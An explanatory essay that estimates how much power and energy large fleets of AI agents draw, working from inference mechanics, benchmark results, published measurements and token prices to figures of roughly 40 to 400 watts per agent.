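# Does energy supply limit large fleets of AI agents working on open-ended problems?

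## What it means for energy to limit a fleet of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It plans, calls tools such as a web search or a program that executes code, reads the results and continues, without a person directing each step. A fleet is many agents running at the same time, for one operator or on one problem. Each agent occupies computer chips while it works, and these draw electricity. Developers now run tens of thousands of agents at once, and some forecasts include millions working without pause on open-ended problems, such as an unsolved conjecture in mathematics, where no one knows a method of solution or how much work would be enough. Whether the supply of electricity could stop or slow such a fleet depends partly on engineering and partly on what "limit" means.

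Agents differ from chatbots mainly in how long they run. A chatbot exchange often ends after one reply, whereas OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that can run for minutes or hours, calling tools and revising their work. People often call this autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, uses that word only for automation without a human in the loop and makes no claim about independent will. This definition is enough for calculating electricity use.

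### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, and inference is running the trained model to produce output. The weights are stored in the chips' memory, and much of the energy used in inference goes to moving them from there to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

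Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole input at once, so one reading of the weights serves thousands of tokens. In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, and the chips must read the weights again for each one, so memory speed tends to limit decode. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that this is typical in long sessions, but that memory speed does not typically limit prefill.

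Two techniques make long sessions practical. The KV cache stores intermediate results for every token so far, which lets the model continue a session without reprocessing earlier tokens. A group of chips also serves many requests together in a batch, reading the model's weights once to generate one token for each request.

To illustrate how the two interact with invented round numbers, suppose a group of chips holds 100 gigabytes of weights and can read 10,000 gigabytes a second. It can read the weights 100 times a second, so a single agent would get 100 tokens a second. Fifty agents in a batch would each get nearly as many, for a total of almost 5,000 tokens a second, as long as their sessions are short. But the chips must also read each agent's KV cache. Once the sessions are long enough for each cache to fill 2 gigabytes, the fifty caches together are as large as the weights, so every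 pass takes twice as long and each agent drops to 50 tokens a second. The chips still draw roughly the same power. An agent's share of that power therefore varies with how many agents the chips serve, how fast they serve them, and how long all the sessions have become.

### Watts and watt-hours

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total it uses over a period, measured in watt-hours. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 100 watt-hours, and so does a 10-watt bulb that burns for ten hours, but the kettle needs wiring that can carry two hundred times the power. An average American home uses around 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts. A megawatt (a million watts) would supply roughly 800 such homes, and a gigawatt roughly 800,000.

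The size of a fleet determines how much power it needs, measured in watts, while the work of solving a problem determines how much energy is used, measured in watt-hours. One million agents working for a year use the same energy as twelve million identical agents working for a month, but the larger fleet needs twelve times the power. People who worry that energy will limit AI usually mean power, the megawatts that can reach a particular site at a particular moment.

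### Fleets in use, and a fleet of one million

The clearest public count of a working fleet comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which cites Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as "over 30,000". The count leaves out Anthropic's other platforms and all other companies. Anthropic also analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of them came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, day and night, which suggests that agents write in short bursts with tool calls between them.

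Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents, which employees direct, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio was 19 to one in Anthropic's research organisations, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. OpenAI reported that by June 2026 the heaviest one per cent of daily users of Codex, its coding agent, were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to more than two and a half agents working around the clock for each user. All these figures come from the companies themselves.

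Existing hardware could probably run much larger fleets than those known today. Epoch AI estimated, from usage and chip figures for about September 2025, that OpenAI could deploy on the order of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It divided the number of tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5 model generates in a day, about 19 trillion, by the number that match one person's working day. If that number is based on human thinking speed, it is about 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers. If it is based on the tokens GPT-5 actually uses for software tasks, it is 800,000 to 8 million, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how many tokens match a day's work, which buying or counting more chips would not remove.

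A digital worker in this sense is also a different unit from an agent. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without a break produces 4.3 million tokens a day, which is about half a digital worker at one end of the GPT-5 range and about five at the other. Anyone comparing fleet sizes across forecasts has to check which unit each one uses.

A fleet of one million agents working for a year on an unsolved conjecture would be about 33 times the size of Anthropic's August count, and would deliver 8.76 billion agent-hours if no agent ever paused. No single session would have to last the year. Anthropic found that in early January 2026, only one in a thousand interactive turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, ran longer than about 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025. A turn is the stretch that the model works before control returns to the user. Sessions without a person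 in them can run longer, but a million agents for a year is best read as a million sessions running at once, with the operator starting a new one whenever one ends.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the limit, so that more of it, and of nothing else, would raise output. If every agent needs a fixed amount of power, chip capacity and money, the largest possible fleet is the smallest of three numbers:

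$$N_{\max} = \min(N_{\text{power}},\ N_{\text{chips}},\ N_{\text{money}})$$

Here $N_{\text{power}}$ is the number of agents that the available power can run, $N_{\text{chips}}$ the number that the chips can serve, and $N_{\text{money}}$ the number that the budget can pay for. The smallest of the three limits the fleet, so raising the others doesn't add agents. These numbers are not quite fixed, since newer chips can run more agents per megawatt, but the formula is close enough to reason with.

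The trouble lies in the word "output", which can mean agents running or problems solved. "Does energy limit the fleet?" therefore contains at least three questions:

1. Can the available supply power the fleet at all?
2. Is power the first input to run out as the fleet grows?
3. Would more power bring solutions sooner?

Suppose an operator's site has enough power for 12,000 agents but only enough chips for 8,000. Chips limit the fleet to 8,000, and adding power would not let the operator run more. If the operator then buys enough chips for 15,000 agents, the fleet can grow only to 12,000, because power is now the limit.

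Whether more power would then bring a solution sooner depends on the problem. If the problem breaks into a million separate cases that take one agent-hour each, 12,000 agents would finish in 83 hours, and enough extra power to run 15,000 would cut that to 67. But suppose the problem is a proof in thirty steps, where each step builds on the one before and takes a day, and only fifty approaches are worth trying at each step. Fifty agents would finish the proof in thirty days, and 15,000 would take just as long. Power limits the size of the fleet in both cases, but it delays the solution only in the first.

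Claims about bottlenecks are hard to assess without knowing which question they answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the automation of AI research, includes a scenario in which progress stalls, with energy and chip shortages among the possible causes. According to The Decoder, the company thinks this is unlikely because progress shows no sign of flattening so far. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because progress can continue while power limits its pace, as long as the power supply is growing too. The current trend is also little guide to what would happen with a fleet thirty times larger than today's.

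Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that people are the scarce input, at least for ordinary office and engineering work. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for agent output, and calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. More power for that fleet would often produce more unread text. The finding does not apply directly to the million agents working on their conjecture, because software can check a formal proof without a person reading it. Other problems involve delays that no fleet can shorten, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use, an example from Anthropic's essay cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

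### The four numbers behind a fleet's power

A simple identity gives the power that a fleet draws:

$$P = N \times a \times p \times k$$

A fleet's average power is $P = N \times a \times p \times k$, where $N$ is the number of agents, $a$ is the share of time each is active, $p$ is the chip power per active agent, and $k$ is an overhead factor for everything else that must run alongside the chips. The product $p \times k$ is the all-in power of an active agent. The formula holds by definition, so people who disagree about a fleet's power must disagree about at least one of these four numbers. Multiplying $P$ by the hours of operation, 8,760 for a year, gives the energy. In a fleet of a million agents that never pause, each extra watt of all-in power per agent adds a megawatt.

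**Number of agents.** The operator chooses $N$, up to whatever limit is reached first. $N$ may include agents that are open but paused, and $a$ has to cover the same agents.

The share of time an agent is active depends on what it has to wait for. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, which would leave them active for a fifth of the time at most. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, attributes 80% of session *delays* to such waits. In that case, an agent could be delayed for only a quarter of its session, mostly by people, and be active for the rest. For a fleet of a million agents, the first figure implies that at most 200,000 are at work at a given moment, while the second could allow 750,000. Agents working on a conjecture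 with automatic proof checking would wait mostly for their tools, so they could be active for a much larger share of the time than agents in an office.

Waiting also saves less electricity than the identity suggests if the operator reserves chips for each agent. The operator gets the full saving only if the chips serve other agents in the meantime. A paused agent's KV cache takes up memory that other agents could use, but if the operator discards the cache, the chips must repeat the prefill when the agent resumes.

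**Chip power per active agent.** As in the batch example above, $p$ is the power of a group of chips divided by the number of agents they serve at once. It rises with the size of the model, the length of the sessions and the speed at which the operator wants each agent to write, and it falls as chips improve. A figure for $p$ therefore means little without a stated speed, and engineers often give the inverse, agents per megawatt at that speed. The chips' raw compute capacity is a poor guide to $p$. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of agentic inference capacity at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for compute capacity, so a forecaster who scaled last year's fleet by compute capacity alone would have undercounted this year's by more than 40%.

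The overhead factor $k$ covers the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips, the networking between them, the cooling, and the losses in converting and distributing electricity. It depends on the site's design and climate, and on the tools the agents use. Checking a proof takes some time on an ordinary processor, but an agent that tests its ideas by training other models or running large physical simulations may use more power for its tools than for generating its own text. For a fleet of such agents, $k$ is no longer a modest multiplier, and the sum needs a separate term for the tools.

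## How much power one agent draws

Published figures for the chip power of one working agent range from about 11 watts to more than 1,700. The 11-watt agent shares a current-generation rack with thousands of others, while the 1,700-watt agent runs alone on an older eight-chip server. Busy chips draw only somewhat more power than lightly loaded ones, so most of the difference comes from how many agents share them.

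### Why agents share chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) presents a simple model of inference in which a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips, working as one system, serves Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000.

Every stage of this work has a compute time, which is the number of arithmetic operations divided by the rack's arithmetic speed. It also has a memory time, which is the number of bytes to move divided by the speed of the memory. Chips can calculate and move data simultaneously, so Epoch AI takes whichever time is longer:

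$$t = \max(t_{\text{compute}},\ t_{\text{memory}})$$

In prefill, the arithmetic for each user's 8,000 tokens takes about 1 millisecond. The weights fill 500 gigabytes and the memory delivers 576,000 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. With more than a few users, the arithmetic takes far longer than the reading, so compute limits the speed of prefill.

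In decode, the rack reads the weights a thousand times, once for each token of the answers. These reads take about 868 milliseconds in total, and each one serves all the users. Each user adds about half a millisecond to read their KV cache and about half a millisecond for arithmetic.

Operators can overlap the two stages. While decode waits for memory, the idle arithmetic circuits start on the next batch's prefill. The time to serve $B$ users is then the larger of all the arithmetic and all the memory traffic:

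$$t_{\text{cycle}} \approx \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

The two are equal at about 870 users. Below that number, memory is the limit, and an extra user costs little because the 869 milliseconds are already there to share. Above it, arithmetic is the limit. Each new user then adds a full 1.5 milliseconds to everyone's wait, and the rack's total output stops growing. Putting four batch sizes into the formula gives these results:

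| Users at once | Time to write 1,000 tokens for each | Tokens a second, whole rack | Tokens a second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 s | 11,400 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 s | 667,000 | 130 |

When a rack serves 100 users instead of 10, its total output rises almost tenfold and each user's output slows by only 5%. Increasing the number of users from 870 to 5,000 slows every user without raising total output.

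Chips in real racks run below their rated speeds. Epoch AI calibrated its model against 111 test runs from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, which cut the estimate for a full rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Both estimates allow for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in one pass.

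Direct measurements show the same difference between reading and writing tokens. In tests on NVIDIA's older A100 chip with two small models, *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) found that the energy needed to read, or prefill, a token did not change with batch size. The energy needed to write a token fell almost in inverse proportion to batch size, down to a small floor. Batching therefore greatly reduces the energy per token written but not per token read, and agents read far more tokens than they write.

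### Why long sessions take more power

Epoch AI counted 48,000 GB200 and newer GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 and applied its calibrated model to them. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the racks could together generate about 20 billion tokens a second. That total falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million with 128,000. Increasing the input 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, therefore cuts the output 40-fold.

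The fall is steeper than the growth in input because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input more than doubles the arithmetic in prefill. The KV caches also grow in proportion to the input. At 25,000 tokens of input, extra users stop adding output once the batch size reaches about 130, down from about 870.

The figure for 128,000 tokens is pessimistic for most agents. Each request in the model starts with a full prefill and ends after 1,000 tokens of output, as if the operator discarded the agent's cache at every pause. An agent that keeps its cache between turns only needs to prefill the new tokens.

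The memory needed for caches can limit the number of agents before processing speed does. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed real Claude Code sessions run by SemiAnalysis staff. In their tests with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, half the requests had more than 88,000 tokens of input. When a server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips ran 384 of these sessions at once, 91% of the input it needed was already in the chips' own memory. On an eight-chip B200 server running 196 sessions, the figure was only 73%, and the server fetched much of the rest from slower memory.

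The B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, compared with 22 million on the B200 server, even though the B300 has only 50% more memory. The model's weights take up the same space on either server, so all the extra memory can go to caches.

An agent can also use more energy per turn as a session grows, even when its power barely changes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a coding agent working alone on a server. The server's power stayed nearly level, but later turns tended to take longer and so used more energy.

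### Agents per megawatt

Epoch AI's model treats requests as independent of one another. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a system can serve, using recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software projects. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports sessions of up to 200 turns and inputs of about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of about 27,000. Outputs are short, with a median of about 150 tokens, according to the benchmark's results page, *AA-AgentPerf*.

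The test replays these sessions as simulated agents, all running at once. After each tool call, the agent waits instead of running the tool. The wait times are drawn from real tool durations and, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, last up to 5 seconds, with a median of about 1 second.

At launch, the software doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then searched for the largest number that met it. The easiest target required 75% of requests to run at 20 tokens a second or faster and 95% of requests to produce a first token within 10 seconds. Artificial Analysis divides the results by the measured power of the chips and their memory, not the chips' rated maximum.

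NVIDIA, which designs the chips, reports 61,400 agents per megawatt on its GB300 rack and 2,600 on its older H200, both running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second. That is about 16 watts of chip power per agent on the GB300 and 385 watts on the H200.

The difference comes from how many agents share each chip. Each GB300 chip served 57.5 agents, while each H200 chip served 1.4, or about eleven per eight-chip server. DeepSeek V4 Pro's roughly 1.6 trillion weights leave little room for caches on older chips. Quilici and colleagues also attribute the H200's weakness under heavy load to its limited memory.

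Part of the gap may come from tuning. NVIDIA submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 one in-house and cautions that it may have more room for improvement. Artificial Analysis also lists speed tiers of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second for this model, while NVIDIA lists 30, 100 and 300, so a figure for "tier 1" could refer to either of two speeds.

The simulated agents are also active most of the time. At 30 tokens a second, a typical output of 150 tokens takes 5 seconds, and the agent then waits about a second for a tool. The 16-watt figure therefore fits agents working on a conjecture better than agents waiting for office staff to reply. If checking a proof took minutes, the same chips could serve more agents, provided there was room to store the waiting agents' caches.

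These numbers go out of date quickly. Quilici and colleagues report that one change to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, raised output by 27% in a test with 384 sessions. The change stopped SGLang from preparing new code for every session length.

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the agent counts with curves of total throughput against the speed of each agent, and added newer models. New hardware could make a larger difference. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Vera Rubin NVL72 has up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of its predecessor, a GB300 rack, on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the 30-fold gain held at 30 tokens a second, an agent would need about half a watt of chip power.

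The multiple probably doesn't hold at every speed, because "up to" refers to the most favourable point on the curve. NVIDIA also made the measurement itself, using sessions from SemiAnalysis, and published it before SemiAnalysis had reviewed it. Such multiples vary a good deal even for hardware already in wide use. The same announcement puts the GB300's advantage over the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, at up to 15 times on this model, while NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* puts it at up to 25 times.

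### From chip power to all-in power

The 16 watts cover only the AI chips and their memory. Several sources allow an estimate of the overhead factor, $k$, that turns chip power into all-in power:

- Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of published energy estimates, derives a factor of 1.72 from Google's production data. AI chips used 58% of the energy of a typical text prompt, and the rest went to ordinary processors, idle backup machines, cooling and electrical losses.
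- *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) puts the chips' share of data-centre power at 50% to 70%, which gives a factor between 1.4 and 2.
- Luo and colleagues found that readings from the AI chips alone missed 41% to 45% of their server's power. Adding 13% for cooling and losses in the building, the median of the values in Bahi's sources, gives a factor of 1.9 to 2.1.
- Colossus, a supercomputer belonging to the company xAI, draws 150 megawatts in total and about 70 in its AI chips, according to Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*. That is a factor of 2.1.

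Applying a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 raises the GB300 agent's power draw from 16 watts to about 28 to 35 watts all-in, and the H200 agent's from 385 watts to roughly 660 to 820 watts.

By the same figures, a GB300 chip that serves 57.5 agents at 16 watts each draws about 0.94 kilowatts, so a rack of 72 chips draws about 67 kilowatts. With overhead, the rack accounts for roughly 116 to 144 kilowatts of the site's power, and 130 kilowatts is a reasonable middle value. This is an estimate from benchmark results, and none of the overhead factors comes from a GB300 rack. SemiAnalysis's *Energy per token* recommends checking how a rack's power figure is labeled, because values for provisioned all-in power include facility overhead that measured values leave out.

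The rack estimate lets us check NVIDIA's result against Epoch AI's model. Dividing the model's total output by 48,000 racks gives the output per rack. Dividing that by 35 tokens a second, the lowest speed Epoch AI allows, gives the number of agents a rack can serve. Dividing a rack's 130 kilowatts by that number gives the all-in power of each agent.

| Input per request | Output of all racks, tokens a second | Agents per rack | All-in power per agent |
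|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 11,900 | 11 W |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3,570 | 36 W |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 300 | 440 W |

The middle row is the closest to AA-AgentPerf, where the mean input is 27,000 tokens, and its 36 watts per agent is close to the 28 to 35 watts from NVIDIA's result. But both estimates use the same rack power, so the comparison tests only the number of agents per rack. NVIDIA's figures imply 4,140 agents at 30 tokens a second, compared with Epoch AI's 3,570 at 35. In both cases, the rack generates about 125,000 tokens a second.

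The close agreement is partly luck. Epoch AI's model includes a full prefill for every request, which raises its agents' power draw relative to the benchmark, but it also assumes they run a smaller AI model, which lowers it.

The SemiAnalysis sessions suggest that an agent can handle long inputs on far less than 440 watts. If a B300 chip also draws about 0.94 kilowatts, the server running 384 sessions used about 20 watts of chip power per session, or around 40 watts in total, even though half the inputs were longer than 88,000 tokens. These figures are too low for a fleet that never pauses, because SemiAnalysis kept the original gaps between requests when it replayed the sessions. Still, reusing the cache clearly saves a lot of power.

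### Faster agents or more of them

An operator can use the same chips to run a few fast agents or many slow ones. Forkast, a news site, reported that the GB300 rack can run 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second, or about 11 watts of chip power per agent. NVIDIA's figure at 30 tokens a second was 61,400 agents per megawatt, or about 16 watts each.

Multiplying the number of agents by their speed gives about 1.8 million tokens a second per megawatt at both speeds, so each token takes about half a joule of chip energy. Between these two speeds, slowing the agents down lets a megawatt run more of them but produces no more text. For example, a fleet with 50% more agents, each working at two thirds of its former speed, would produce the same output.

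At high speeds, further gains in speed take much more energy per token. If the rack in the first table always draws 130 kilowatts, a token takes about 0.2 joules with 870 agents each writing 770 tokens a second, and about 11 joules with 10 agents each writing 1,140. The agents in the smaller group are 50% faster but use nearly 60 times as much energy per token, because the energy used to read the model's weights is divided among ten agents instead of hundreds. A nearly empty rack would draw somewhat less than 130 kilowatts, and real speeds would be lower in both cases, but the faster agents would still use much more energy per token.

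Luo and colleagues measured a milder version of this on a server with two Blackwell chips, which answered chat requests using a model with 27 billion weights. As the load rose from 1 to 16 requests a second, output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second, while the server's power draw rose only from 1,185 to 1,375 watts. Energy per token therefore fell by a factor of 3.2.

Users waiting for answers want them quickly, which pushes operators towards fast settings that draw more power per agent. A fleet working on a conjecture has no user waiting, so it can run at slow, high-throughput settings. Quilici and colleagues list very long-running agents among the practical uses for these settings. However, slow agents would delay the result if the problem consists of a long chain of dependent steps.

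### The 348-watt-hour query

Kim and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST found far higher numbers. They measured 348 watt-hours for one query to an agent. They calculated that 13.7 billion such queries a day, as many as Google Search handles, would need 199 gigawatts, which is over 40% of the average load on the entire US grid.

A "query" here is a long task in which the agent answers a question by combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. The agent used Reflexion, a method in which an agent reviews its failed attempts and tries again. It ran on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, served by eight A100 chips. The average query took 12 minutes, so 348 watt-hours works out to an average draw of about 1,740 watts, or roughly 220 watts per chip. An agent drawing 40 watts would use 8 watt-hours in the same time.

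The power is so high because the eight chips served one query at a time. They sat idle whenever the agent waited for Wikipedia. In separate tests with a smaller model, the chip was idle for up to 54.5% of an agent's running time.

Kim and colleagues also measured the effect of serving many queries at once. With the smaller model and a simpler method, this raised the number of queries completed per second by a factor of 25 on the Wikipedia questions and 6.2 on an online shopping task, while roughly doubling the average wait. If the large model gained as much and its chips drew no more power, the 348 watt-hours would fall to between about 14 and 56. Busier chips would draw more power, so the saving would be smaller, but still large.

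Energy use also depends on the agent's method. LATS, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, used 158 watt-hours with the same model and answered 82% of the questions correctly. The widely quoted figure is for Reflexion, which used more energy and answered 67% correctly.

The 199-gigawatt figure is 348 watt-hours per query multiplied by 13.7 billion queries a day, divided by 24 hours. At 12 minutes per query, about 114 million agents would be running at any moment. Each would have eight chips to itself, which would take more than 900 million chips altogether. Epoch AI counted 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025. Any operator that had to buy 900 million chips would share them among agents.

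Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they left out batching, but call their estimate conservative because they counted only chip energy, assumed modest use in their base case (71.4 million queries a day), and used a model much smaller than the largest ones. Including the energy used outside the chips would roughly double the figure, but batching would reduce it by a much larger factor.

The point about model size is also weaker than it looks, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights per token, fewer than the 70 billion that Llama uses. DeepSeek needs far more memory than Llama, however, so its size is still a disadvantage.

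An agent with a server to itself draws about as much power on recent hardware. Luo and colleagues ran a coding agent alone on their two-chip Blackwell server, which drew 1,406 watts on average, 785 of them in the AI chips. The server used 63 times as much energy per token running the agent as it did when busy with chat requests. Some of that gap comes from the agent's growing sessions and its pauses for tools, so batching alone would not have closed it. But newer chips clearly don't make an agent energy-efficient if it runs alone on them.

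According to Bahi, published estimates of the energy used by a single chatbot answer differ by a factor of about 100, mostly because researchers count different parts of the system and different units of work. Five independent estimates for the default models of large chat services agree within a factor of 1.8 when adjusted to count the same things. Bahi rates the agent estimates, which analysts derived from token counts, as the least certain in the database.

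### 40 watts and 400 watts

For a fleet on current hardware, about 40 watts is a reasonable low figure for the all-in power of an active agent, and about 400 watts a reasonable high one. The low figure applies when all of these conditions hold:

- The agents run on GB300-class racks, with thousands of them sharing each rack.
- Their inputs average around 25,000 tokens.
- Each agent writes about 30 to 35 tokens a second.

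The high figure of 400 watts applies to the same kind of racks at the same speed, when the agents work with about 128,000 tokens of input and the chips must reprocess all of it for every 1,000 tokens of output. Agents on an open-ended problem may well accumulate that much input. Whether they draw close to 400 watts depends largely on whether the operator has enough memory to keep their caches.

Real agents can fall outside this range. An agent with short inputs could need as little as 11 watts. One running on H200 chips would need 660 watts or more, and one with a server to itself would need well over 1,000. Both ends of the range assume light tools, such as searches and short programs.

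Model size is another uncertainty. Both figures are for open models with 1 to 1.6 trillion weights, and developers rarely publish the size of their best closed models. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models. It has 2.8 trillion weights, too many to fit on an eight-chip B200 server. Agents running on a model of that size would probably need more power than estimated here.

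A million agents running nonstop would draw 40 megawatts at 40 watts each, about as much as 33,000 American homes. At 400 watts each, they would draw 400 megawatts.

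## How much energy a day's work or a hard problem takes

An agent that draws 40 watts uses about 0.3 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day, and one that draws 400 watts uses about 3. Both figures come from open models. Developers of closed models do publish prices, which have to cover electricity among other costs, so a second method estimates how much of the cost of a piece of work pays for electricity. This is often the only method available for a single project, such as an attempt to prove a conjecture.

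### From price to energy

A model published in 2026, by an author with a background in engineering and energy, applies this method to human labour. It estimates the electricity AI would need to match one person's eight-hour workday, using five inputs:

| Input | Central value |
|---|---|
| Tokens read and written per workday | 12 million |
| Price of tokens | $1.40 per million |
| Share of revenue spent on running the AI for customers | 60% |
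| Share of that spending that goes on electricity | 12% |
| Price of electricity | $0.06 per kilowatt-hour |

The tokens for a workday cost $16.80. The provider spends about $10 of this on delivery, including about $1.20 on electricity, which buys 20 kilowatt-hours:

$$E = \frac{12 \times \$1.40 \times 0.60 \times 0.12}{\$0.06} \approx 20\ \text{kWh}$$

That is an average of 2.5 kilowatts over eight hours. A billion such workers would use about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 15% of the world's current electricity consumption.

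The last three inputs don't depend on the task. Together they give 0.60 × 0.12 / 0.06, or 1.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar spent on tokens, so multiplying a token bill in dollars by 1.2 gives a rough estimate of the energy used in kilowatt-hours.

The 2.5-kilowatt figure seems somewhat doubtful because it is higher than the 1.4 kilowatts that Luo and colleagues measured for an agent with a whole server to itself. At 2.5 kilowatts each, a million workers would draw 2.5 gigawatts, compared with the 40 to 400 megawatts estimated from measurements for a million agents.

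### Why token use is the weakest input

The first version of the model used about 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million. With the other inputs unchanged, a workday would have cost $700 and used 840 kilowatt-hours, 42 times the current estimate. The author lowered both figures after a reader pointed to data from SemiAnalysis, whose analysts use agents to build charts and financial models. The reader roughly estimated from the data that eight hours of this work cost $7 to $30 in tokens.

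*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), the SemiAnalysis article behind those figures, puts the average price of agent tokens at $0.99 per million for Claude Opus 4.7. That is far below the list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output because agents mostly reread text already in the KV cache, which costs only $0.50 per million tokens.

*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gives medians per request for GitHub Copilot's coding agent in real use: 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 of them from the cache, and 247 output tokens. At Opus 4.7 prices, the cached input would cost 3.2 cents, the 5,000 new input tokens 2.5 cents and the output 0.6 cents. The total of 6.3 cents is $0.92 per million tokens, close to the SemiAnalysis figure.

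A total token count is a poor guide to energy use unless the cached share is also given, because a million tokens of mostly cached input take much less energy than a million new ones.

Prices can also change while energy use stays the same. According to CloudZero, a company that sells software for tracking cloud costs, Anthropic charges $4 for input, $20 for output and $0.20 for cached input on Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. The Copilot request would cost 40% less at those prices, so the energy estimated from its price would also fall by 40%, even if the chips used just as much.

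The author's own sensitivity test found that token use affects the result more than any other input. The 12 million is an average over a range from 500,000 to 70 million, and a few very high values pull it up. There are several reasons to doubt it for hard research:

- Analysts' charts and routine software tasks may be the easiest work to hand over. Work that needs more judgement or more background could take far more tokens.
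- One eight-hour task may need more tokens than eight one-hour tasks, because the agent has to plan, keep track of its progress and recover from mistakes.
- The estimate treats a workday's task as done if the agent would succeed half the time. Users who need a correct result have to pay for the failures too.

An unsolved conjecture is harder still to fit into this scheme, since nobody knows how many human workdays it would take.

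### Why the two methods disagree

The price method gives 20 kilowatt-hours for a workday, about 63 times the 0.32 kilowatt-hours that an agent uses in eight hours at 40 watts. Much of the gap probably comes from two inputs to the price method that are too high for the strongest models.

The figure of 60% of revenue spent on delivery comes from the reported profit margins of whole companies. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, an online analysis, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the gross margin on Opus 4.7 is more than 70%, which would leave less than 30% of the price for delivery.

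The other is electricity's share of the delivery cost, which works out to 3.5%, not 12%. The same analysis puts the cost of one gigawatt of GB200 racks at $15 billion a year. Running at full power all year, the racks would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $530 million at six cents each.

With 30% and 3.5% in place of the original values, a dollar of tokens takes about 0.175 kilowatt-hours instead of 1.2, and a workday takes 2.9 instead of 20. Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. A megawatt running all year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, which is also about 0.175 per dollar of that revenue.

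This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because both margins come from SemiAnalysis and the $50 million is a peak. Companies with thinner margins would use more energy per dollar. Still, the lower estimate is near the middle of Bahi's range for a developer's daily use of coding agents. That range is 1.2 to 5.9 kilowatt-hours, with a median of 2.15.

The remaining ninefold gap has at least two plausible causes. One is that closed models may be much larger than the open ones in the benchmarks. The energy for reading new tokens grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights the model uses for each token, so a model that used 500 billion weights per token would need about ten times as much energy to read them as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which uses 49 billion.

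Providers also keep spare capacity for busy hours, whereas benchmarks run on fully loaded racks. For its estimate of digital workers, Epoch AI assumed that chips in service do only 5% to 30% of the arithmetic they are rated for, compared with about 65% in its best fit to benchmark results.

The comparison also treats an hour of an agent's work as equal to an hour of a person's, which there is little reason to expect. When SemiAnalysis uses Claude Code, it processes about 300 input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, 12 million tokens include only 40,000 output tokens, which an agent writing 30 tokens a second would finish in 22 minutes. But Epoch AI counted 800,000 to 8 million tokens per workday and priced them as output, and the same agent would need 7 to 74 hours to write that many.

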